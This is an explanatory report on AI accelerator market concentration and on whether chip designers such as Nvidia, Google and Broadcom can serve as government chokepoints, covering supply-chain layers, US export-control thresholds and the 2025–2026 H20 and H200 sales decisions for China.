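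In 2025 the average TPU was so much slower than Nvidia's GPUs that it would have meant little for Google to ship more chips than Nvidia. By the third quarter of 2026, however, the 800,000 or so TPUs Broadcom shipped averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, about the same as a Blackwell GPU. Nvidia's next generation is faster, so Google could still build more chips than Nvidia but supply less computing power.

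### Concentration and market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing too many customers. Many economists warn against inferring it directly from the HHI. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro, who argued in 2019 that concentration by itself is not a reliable measure of market power. A market can become concentrated because one firm makes a better or cheaper product and wins customers from its rivals, which is how competition should work. The same year, Steven Berry and colleagues urged economists to study how each industry works before drawing conclusions from its market shares.

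Intel and Nvidia each have about two-thirds of their market, if Nvidia's includes custom accelerators, but their profits differ greatly. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, while Intel's was about 33% in 2024, when its share of x86 processors was even higher than it is now. The two margins are not fully comparable because Intel pays for its own factories. Even so, Intel's large share did not protect it against competition from AMD's better server chips. Nvidia's margin is stronger evidence of market power than its market's HHI score, though a high margin can also result from a better product or a shortage.

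Measured concentration can also depend on how the market is defined. Akimitsu cites research that found that concentration in the same product markets rose nationally in the United States from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally. Another study found that the median HHI of narrowly defined American product markets declined between 1994 and 2019. A national figure can therefore suggest a loss of competition that customers in a particular town, or buyers of a particular product, have not experienced.

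Akimitsu replies that the index is informative when the market's boundary is drawn where substitution is hard. If buyers cannot replace a product with anything outside the market, a high score means they depend on a few suppliers. This is a good argument for treating accelerators separately from CPUs, since a frontier developer cannot train a leading model on CPUs at a reasonable cost. It does not settle whether TPUs belong in the same market as Nvidia's GPUs.

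Competition authorities have a standard test for such cases. They imagine that one firm controls every product inside the proposed boundary, and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by a small amount, often 5%. Suppose this firm sells 100 merchant accelerators at $40,000 each and they cost $10,000 each to make, close to Nvidia's margin. Its profit is $3 million. At $42,000 it earns $32,000 per chip, so it still gains if it loses six sales but not if it loses seven:

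$$94\times\$32{,}000=\$3.008\text{ million}\qquad\qquad 93\times\$32{,}000=\$2.976\text{ million}$$

The market should include custom chips if seven or more of every 100 purchases would move to Google's or Amazon's chips. Otherwise, it consists only of merchant chips, and the relevant score is about 8,680.

In 2026 most buyers probably had few real alternatives to Nvidia, partly because AMD and Broadcom already had more orders than they could fill. That could change as supply improves, but mainly for the largest customers. Custom chips are a real alternative for Anthropic, which already uses them, but not for a small company whose software depends on CUDA.

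The two kinds of customer may therefore be in different markets. A seller that can charge each group a different price can raise prices for small customers without driving away large ones. Epoch AI cites estimates of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for the same Nvidia rack, depending on whether the buyer is one of the largest cloud companies or a smaller one. The index is close to 10,000 for small customers and nearer to 4,820 for Anthropic, but the lower figure overstates the choice available because it includes the TPUs that Google keeps for itself.

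## When a chip designer is a chokepoint

A small AI company that depends on CUDA has to pay roughly what Nvidia charges. That gives Nvidia power over the company's costs, but it gives a government no power over the company's AI models. A government gains that power only if it can direct Nvidia, and if Nvidia has control over its customers, or information about them, that serves the government's purpose.

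### Why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest argument for governing AI through its hardware. An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method. Chips, unlike algorithms, can't be downloaded, and two developers can't both use a chip's full capacity at once.

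Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of computing power. Large AI systems are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws 25.5 megawatts before cooling. OpenAI's computing capacity had reached about 1,900 megawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain. Nvidia leads in design and TSMC in manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

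These properties give governments three capacities. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation is influencing who gets computing power, for example by paying for university researchers to use it. Enforcement is acting against those who break the rules, such as when a cloud company cuts off a customer that skipped a required safety test.

Three of the four properties apply mainly to chips in data centres. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a chip design, and it is a chip's owner who can unplug it. Only supply chain concentration concerns designers directly. The argument is therefore stronger for governing computing power in general than for governing it through Nvidia.

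In Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua divide the supply chain into five steps: design, fabrication, packaging and testing, cloud computing, and the training of large models. They argue that regulators can measure and transfer computing equipment more easily than data or talent. A firm can hand over a data centre, but its researchers can resign if a regulator tries to move them to a competitor. The GPU market shares they give, 62% for Intel, 20% for Nvidia and 18% for AMD, include the simple graphics circuits built into PC processors, so a government that relied on them to find the leading designer of AI chips would have wrongly identified Intel.

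### Denying access and gathering information

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes two ways a state can use a firm or network that others depend on: cutting them off from it (the chokepoint effect) and collecting information about them through it (the panopticon effect). The main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. The United States and its allies could obtain SWIFT's records and exclude a country's banks from the service. The United States could also obtain information from the large American internet companies, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off from the internet.

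Chip designers are better suited to denying access than to gathering information. SWIFT's records stay current because banks send a message through it for every transfer, whereas Nvidia may learn little about a chip after selling it.

### Whether developers depend on a few designers

The case for treating chip designers as chokepoints rests on five claims: advanced AI needs accelerators, few firms design them, users cannot switch to alternatives in time, the designer knows or decides who gets the chips, and a government has authority over the designer. If any of these is false, an order to a designer may not affect the AI developer the government is targeting.

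Better algorithms reduce the need for accelerators. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 accelerators to train today. At the slowest rate, a model of the same ability would take about 1,200 in four years. At the fastest, it would take about 28 in two years, few enough for a smuggler to supply easily. Barnett also notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few.

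However, these estimates are for a fixed level of ability, and leading developers keep trying to build more capable systems. They combine better algorithms with more chips, and OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, according to Epoch AI. These developers therefore still need large numbers of accelerators, even as older abilities take fewer chips to reproduce. Control over designers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it permanently.

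Developers can also split a training run across several sites that exchange data less often. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this makes training harder to detect and shut down, but they still consider export controls relevant. A developer using ten small sites still has to obtain about as many accelerators in total as one using a single large site. Distributed training therefore weakens control through data centres more than control through designers.

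A government's power over chip designers depends less on how many there are than on how many it can direct. The number of designers is growing, now that Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own accelerators, but according to Voronoi's figures for the end of 2025, four American companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) supplied 97% of the computing power sold. If they split that 97% equally, the concentration index (HHI) would fall from about 4,820 to 2,360, but a single US rule would still cover all four. The HHI is therefore a poor guide to a government's power over designers as a group.

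Large developers can switch between these firms. Anthropic already uses accelerators from Google and Amazon, so an order to Nvidia alone would hardly stop it. Such an order would do more harm to small companies that depend on CUDA, and to anyone who needed chips quickly during the 2026 shortage. An order to all American designers would be much harder to avoid. The main alternative would be Chinese chips, and SMIC, which makes them, is struggling to supply even Chinese buyers.

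Even a complete cut-off from new chips takes time to work because installed chips keep running, so it cannot stop a training run that is already under way. It can, however, stop a developer from keeping up with its rivals. If the world's AI computing capacity kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, a developer that had 9% of the total when it lost access to new chips would have 3% a year later and 1% after two years.

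### What designers know and who can direct them

A designer's customer is often not the company that will use the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that designers may deliver chips to a server assembler, which supplies the company that installs the machines. That company may rent them to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so Nvidia's sales records may list Microsoft, Oracle or the AI chip rental company CoreWeave as the buyer of chips that OpenAI uses.

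Smugglers exploit these gaps. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite US export controls, though the number is very uncertain. By Barnett's figures, that many chips would be enough to train a frontier model if one developer could gather them.

Designers know their largest buyers well. Hyperscalers provide more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and orders of that size take a lot of joint planning. When chips are scarce, the designer or its partner decides which customers wait. A designer therefore has control over the first sale, but it can lose track of a chip after that unless a contract or a chip feature requires later owners to report back.

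The claim about government authority holds for only a few governments. The United States can direct Nvidia. India cannot, but it can set conditions on chip sales to Indian customers. Farrell and Newman treat this leverage, which comes from the size of a country's market, as a separate source of power. They also point out that a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as jurisdiction.

American export law lets the government block chip sales abroad, but not domestic sales such as Nvidia's sale of GPUs to Microsoft for a data centre in Texas. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the US government's established power over chip sales does not cover most AI chips.

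Domestic rules have also been less stable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and computing power of large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress could give the government lasting powers over domestic sales. Farrell and Newman observe that institutions can change when a new threat appears, but that people may resist powers a government could later use against them.

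### Five test cases

The case for treating a chip designer as a chokepoint needs a sixth claim, that its chips are specific enough to AI for a control to spare other users. Judged by concentration alone, Intel and AMD would be a better chokepoint than Nvidia. The x86 market has an HHI of 5,506, both firms are American, and AI data centres need CPUs too. But hospitals, banks and schools use the same chips, and a limit on CPU sales strict enough to slow AI would harm all of them. A sales record for a server processor is also weak evidence of whether the buyer works on AI. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding non-AI computing from such controls. Specificity matters less when the target is a single buyer. In 2019, the US government restricted exports to the Chinese CPU designer Hygon without having to restrict CPUs for everyone else.

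Google's TPU accelerators are specific to AI, but Google is both their designer and their main user. If the government told Google to withhold TPUs from a risky project at Google, the company would be policing itself. When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft, officials can compare the two companies' records. For TPUs, they would have to get an independent count from Google's design partners or TSMC.

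Even an accurate count of TPUs would not show how Google uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, which develops Google's leading models, used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s (range 1.0 to 2.5 million) at the end of 2025. Google owned the equivalent of about five million, and the rest went to cloud customers, search, advertising and other work. Google can see how its divisions use the chips, so it could tell a government far more than Nvidia could, but the government would have to take Google's word for much of it.

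Broadcom is almost the reverse case. It uses few of the accelerators it helps design, but Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all rely on it. A government order to Broadcom could therefore delay the chips of several competing AI developers at once. An HHI calculated with each of those companies as a separate designer doesn't reflect this shared dependence. Broadcom also knows how many chips it has ordered from TSMC and who bought them. It is a weaker chokepoint over time because its customers can move. Google has already given part of the TPU work to MediaTek, though moving a whole chip would take years. Broadcom is a good place to count custom chips and to stop them in the short run, but a government would still have to go to Google to change a TPU's features.

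Huawei dominates accelerator design in China and could be a chokepoint for the Chinese government, which can give it orders. The US government lacks that authority, so it has to work through Huawei's suppliers. This has constrained Huawei. The company lost much of its access to TSMC, and later US controls blocked sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

Chinese buyers had time to prepare for the memory controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks of this memory to Chinese customers in December 2024. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so those shipments could equip about 875,000 chips, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2025. A country that expects to lose access to a part can stockpile it and weaken the effect of a control for a year or more.

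The targeted country can also develop a replacement. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines this kind of power as a bargaining advantage "over others in a contained system", and a country with its own supply chain is no longer inside the system. Farrell and Newman mention that Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War by trying to develop wireless. Similarly, Beijing has pushed Chinese data centres to use domestic chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60% while Chinese designers delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs, but it puts those designers five to ten years behind Nvidia and AMD.

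If ten designers each had 10% of the market and TSMC made all their chips, the HHI for design would be 10 × 10² = 1,000, far below the US threshold of 1,800. If a government stopped one designer, that designer's customers could turn to the other nine. Total output might not fall, because TSMC could use the free capacity to make the others' chips. An order to TSMC, however, would stop all ten. A government could still regulate all ten designers with a single rule if they were in its country, but it would need nine other governments to agree if each designer were in a different country.

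The real market outside China resembles this imagined one because the competing designers all rely on TSMC. Their market shares would matter much less to a government with authority over TSMC.

### Designers compared with the rest of the supply chain

Akimitsu calculates the HHI for several layers of the AI supply chain. The table adds the HHI for accelerator design, measured by computing power, and an estimate of how soon a cut-off would begin to affect AI developers. For memory and packaging, the estimate is based on Epoch AI's assumption that chips enter packaging about eight weeks before sale.

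| Layer | HHI | Main firms | Specific to AI? | Time before a cut-off has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | 4,820 | Nvidia, Google | Yes | Days or weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Almost entirely | About two months, or longer with stocks |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | TSMC | Almost entirely | About two months, or longer with stocks |
| EUV lithography | About 10,000 | ASML | No | Years |
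| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | No | Minutes or hours |

A layer can have a high HHI without being useful for governing AI. Chinese producers supply 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, so gallium production has an HHI of 9,804. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. But gallium is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so manufacturers can afford to stockpile it, and it has many uses besides AI.

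TSMC controls both the production of advanced processors and their advanced packaging, but the packaging is more specific to AI. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors, which include those in phones and PCs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took only about 12% of this output but more than 90% of the advanced packaging. A government that wanted to limit AI chips without disrupting the phone market would therefore do better to restrict TSMC's packaging than its production of processors.

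Memory is similar to packaging in this respect, since almost all high-bandwidth memory goes into AI chips. The three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had all effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost by the end of 2025. But SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American, so neither country could cut off the whole supply alone. Farrell and Newman note that states have to work together when the firms they need are in different jurisdictions.

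ASML has a complete monopoly, but a ban on new sales would not affect the machines that TSMC already has. It would take years to have an effect, by stopping chipmakers from adding capacity or a new country from building an advanced factory. It would also affect phones and PCs, and the Dutch government would have to agree to it or be strongly pressured by the United States.

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. The five largest American owners, four of which rent out computing power, held 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chip ownership is a better measure here than Akimitsu's, which covers all kinds of cloud services and by which cloud computing looks competitive. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of that broader market in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

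### Stopping supply

The chip designer is usually the best chokepoint when a government wants to cut off a particular company or country, because the designer knows who is ordering its chips. TSMC knows it is making a million GPUs for Nvidia, but it may not know which will go to Oracle and which to a buyer in Singapore. TSMC could stop a designer's entire output, but it would need the designer's help to stop deliveries to one of the designer's customers.

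TSMC and the memory makers are more useful chokepoints than chip designers when the target is itself a designer, or the whole market. The United States could restrict Huawei's supplies of silicon and memory, for example, but could not tell Huawei whom to sell to. If a group of governments wanted to slow the growth of AI computing everywhere, they could limit packaging or memory without setting separate limits for each designer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that export controls would lose much of their power if the manufacture of advanced chips became less concentrated. An increase in the number of designers would weaken the controls less, as long as they all used the same few factories.

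ASML matters most for limiting how many factories can make advanced chips. A country that cannot buy ASML's EUV machines will find it much harder to set up a rival to TSMC, and a rival would let designers get around every control that depends on TSMC. But a ban on EUV sales can do little about a danger that appears this year.

None of these firms can take back a chip after it has left the supply chain, so a government that wants it back has to turn to the owner. A cloud company, by contrast, can end a customer's access the same day it discovers that the customer is training a dangerous model.

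### Knowing who holds chips

No single firm has a complete list of who holds AI chips. A useful list would combine TSMC's production records, the designers' sales records and the owners' own counts. Suppose TSMC packages a million GPUs for Nvidia, and Nvidia's records show 900,000 sold and 50,000 in stock. Officials who compared the two sets of records would know to look for the other 50,000, which they might never notice were missing from Nvidia's records alone.

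The designer contributes the most to such a list because it knows how many chips there are and who first bought them. For TPUs, Broadcom and MediaTek may know some of this better than Google does, especially when the chips go to an outside customer such as Anthropic. ASML can add almost nothing, since it knows where its machines are but not what chips they have made.

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because a small number of factories make all the new ones. This is a reason to start tracking early. Computing capacity is growing quickly, so a register of only new chips would soon cover most of the world's capacity. The older chips missing from it would matter less each year to frontier developers, but they would still be useful for reproducing earlier models, which takes less computing power every year.

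Trade records can help trace chips that have changed hands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a researcher named Ramli used trade data to detect hidden supply chains that evade export controls. This method can show that chips are probably being diverted, but officials may still have to find the building where they are kept.

### Seeing how chips are used

Designers know least about how customers use their chips. The same GPU can train a chatbot, rank advertisements or simulate a protein, and Nvidia's sales records don't show which. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used by five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Google's five million were a quarter of the world's total, these five developers used about 30% of that total. A government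 that knew who owned every chip would still not know which ones were training the most advanced models.

Cloud companies can see how chips are used much better than chip designers can. They know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which is often enough to recognise a large training run. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should check customers' identities and report very large computing jobs to regulators, but warn that closer monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets. A cloud company can usually report that a customer used 50,000 accelerators for three months without inspecting the customer's model, but that information alone doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

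Cloud companies are less useful sources of information when they develop their own models. Google would again be reporting on itself, and Meta has no cloud business but owns a very large number of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been easier to observe because they rent nearly all their computing power. If both move to their own data centres, as Broadcom expects, a government would have to get this information from the developers.

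## Export controls and the line between CPUs and AI chips

The US government has used its power over chip designers mainly to limit what China can buy. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips there. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. Officials needed a definition of an AI chip that exporters could apply to a specification sheet, and some CPUs now meet that definition.

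### How the rules define an AI chip

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data exchange test. Its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), bases a chip's status on its total processing performance, its performance density and whether it is meant for data centres.

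Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of peak speed:

$$\text{TPP}=2\times\text{MacTOPS}\times\text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, as is standard on specification sheets. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. For example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both give a score of 4,800, the rule's main threshold. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

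Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The bureau added it to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. If a designer splits an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 6,400 into four equal parts, each part has a TPP of only 1,600 but still has a density of 8, so all four remain controlled. The area excludes silicon with older, flat transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by attaching a large, cheap piece of it.

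The 2023 rule set these limits for data-centre chips going to China:

| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Advance notice | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

An exporter selling a chip in the advance-notice band notifies the bureau and waits 25 days for a decision, which works like an expedited licence. For chips that needed a full licence, the bureau's policy was to refuse by default.

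The third test mainly protects gaming cards and PC chips. A chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centres is exempt below a TPP of 4,800, and above that the exporter only has to give advance notice. This test is less objective than the other two because it depends partly on how the designer markets the chip.

### An H100 and a Xeon on the same scale

Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so

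$$\text{TPP}=989.5\times16=15{,}832.$$

The 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second gives the same result. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for matrices in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, but the rule does not count this higher speed. The GPU's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. The H100's TPP and density are both more than three times the limits of 4,800 and 5.92.

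CPU makers rarely publish operations per second. CSET therefore multiplied the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, a server CPU from late 2023, has 64 cores. Each contains a matrix unit that performs 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and all the cores together can run at 2.9 billion cycles per second:

$$2{,}048\times64\times2.9\text{ billion}\approx380.1\text{ trillion}\qquad\qquad\text{TPP}=380.1\times8\approx3{,}041$$

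The processor has about 1,530 square millimetres of silicon, so its performance density is about 2.0. That and its TPP put it in the advance-notice band. Without the matrix units, each core would perform 256 operations per cycle and the TPP would be only about 380.

The result also depends on which clock speed the exporter uses. At the base speed Intel guarantees for this Xeon, 1.9 billion cycles per second, the chip's TPP is 1,992 and its density is 1.3, so it needs no notice. CSET used the higher speed where Intel published one, since the rule is based on the theoretical maximum, but noted that the bureau had not said which speed is correct and recommended that it give CPU makers a standard method.

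### Whether to exempt CPUs

CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products and found 13 Xeons that appeared to fall in the advance-notice band. It also found four processors that might need a full licence: three versions of Prodigy, from the start-up Tachyum, and Tesla's D1.

The AI chip control applies to any integrated circuit with a digital processor that passes the thresholds, so it covers a fast enough CPU, though the bureau probably did not intend this. Its list of examples includes GPUs, TPUs and several other kinds of chip, but not CPUs. In the same rule, the bureau did name CPUs in a separate and much broader anti-terrorism control, which starts at 8 trillion operations per second.

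The main argument against an exemption is that CPUs can run trained models. Alibaba's cloud business advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for this work, and the South Korean company Naver replaced Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications. If Chinese companies ran more of their models on CPUs, they could use more of their scarce AI chips for training.

However, CSET expected Intel and AMD could easily make compliant versions for China by switching off the matrix units, so the control might achieve little. It could still worry Chinese buyers into choosing domestic CPUs from Loongson, Alibaba's T-Head or Huawei's HiSilicon, giving those designers more money to improve their products. Intel had a lot to lose, since China provided 27% of its revenue in 2023, though that figure covers all its products, not just CPUs.

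For large models, controlling CPUs seems to have little benefit. Five of the Xeons above together have roughly the peak speed of one H100. Each also reads its memory only about a tenth as fast as an H100 does, which matters more when a model writes text for users. But CPUs are improving, and CSET had predicted that more of them would pass the thresholds. Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, released in September 2024, has a TPP of about 6,700 by CSET's method, which is high enough to require a full licence. At its base speed, its TPP is about 4,200.

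The bureau's later rules still define controlled chips by their performance, so the question about CPUs remains. A January 2025 rule did address a related weakness that CSET identified. Foundries used to treat high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as signs that a customer had ordered a restricted AI chip. Few CPUs have such memory, so a Chinese designer's powerful CPU could pass this check. The rule requires foundries to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is specific evidence against it. In November 2026 the bureau reduced the ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

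### Chips made to fit the limits

Nvidia responded to each rule by making a chip that fell just outside it. After the October 2022 rule, it reduced the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 to make the H800. Both kept the arithmetic speed of the originals, so they were nearly as useful for many kinds of training.

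The 2023 rule stopped sales of both chips by dropping the connection test. Nvidia then made the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are just below the advance-notice limits of 2,400 and 3.2. TPP does not measure memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory, which keeps it useful for running trained models.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
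| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Allowed until April 2025, then under licence from that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Possible under licence from January 2026 |

Other designers also made reduced versions of their chips for China. CSET lists Chinese versions of Intel's Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3, and AMD made a reduced accelerator called the MI308. Nvidia also produced a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card, the 4090D, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,700.

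Designers can work out from any published threshold what they can still sell. That isn't always a failure, since the H20 was much slower than the H100. The problem was more serious with the A800 and H800, because the bureau had chosen a limit that designers could meet without making their chips much worse for AI.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security also used it to control the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally repealed most of it only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied.

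The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales, then said three months later that it would allow them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The April restriction, which also covered AMD's MI308, referred to the H20's memory and connection speeds, an acknowledgement that TPP alone had missed what made the chip useful. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supply orders it could no longer use.

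In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. The arrangement was legally doubtful because American law forbids fees for export licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also raised little money. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

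### The H200 decision and its conditions

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% cut for the government, according to JD Supra. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so the government could collect the 25% as an import tariff. A tariff avoids the legal problem of charging for exports.

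The policy took effect in January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would review applications case by case, rather than presume refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is closer to both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives them a TPP of around 40,000, so they do not qualify.

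The exporter also has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users;
- total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before export.

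The volume limit is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could have sold 500,000 to China, which would have increased the AI computing capacity Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by nearly half. The condition about delays to American customers could be stricter in practice, because AI chips were scarce throughout 2026.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued for the policy on the grounds that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The idea is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips keep using its CUDA software, and Nvidia receives revenue that would otherwise go to Huawei.

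### China's limits on buying

Before the rule took effect, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by July, although the US government had approved sales (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

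ByteDance and Tencent received the first significant deliveries of H200s in August, after China started to grant import licences case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. The Chinese government could therefore give its leading AI companies some of Nvidia's computing power while keeping most of the domestic market for Chinese designers.

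Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At Epoch AI's estimated price of $22,000 to $30,000 for an H200, that would be about 80,000 to 109,000 chips. Their combined peak speed would be less than a fifth of that of the chips Huawei sold in all of 2025. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

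On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and was forecasting no such sales. In less than two years, Nvidia's legal sales to China had stopped because of an American restriction, stayed low because of Chinese pressure on buyers, recovered and stopped again. This gave Chinese companies planning data centres good reason to want a domestic supplier, even one with slower chips.

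### Remote access and the Senate hearing

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. The bureau restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each, which together draw about one megawatt before cooling. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among them.

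Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already providing this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The chip designer is still responsible for the first export, but control now depends much more on knowing what the data centre's customers do, which the designer may not see.

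Two weeks later, on 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, who had by then returned as Nvidia's chief executive. In their opening statements, senators from both parties demanded stricter controls (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door to China "must be slammed shut" for advanced chips, and objected to Chinese developers remotely using such chips in Southeast Asia. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, blamed both the Trump administration and Nvidia for allowing sales that could help China's military.

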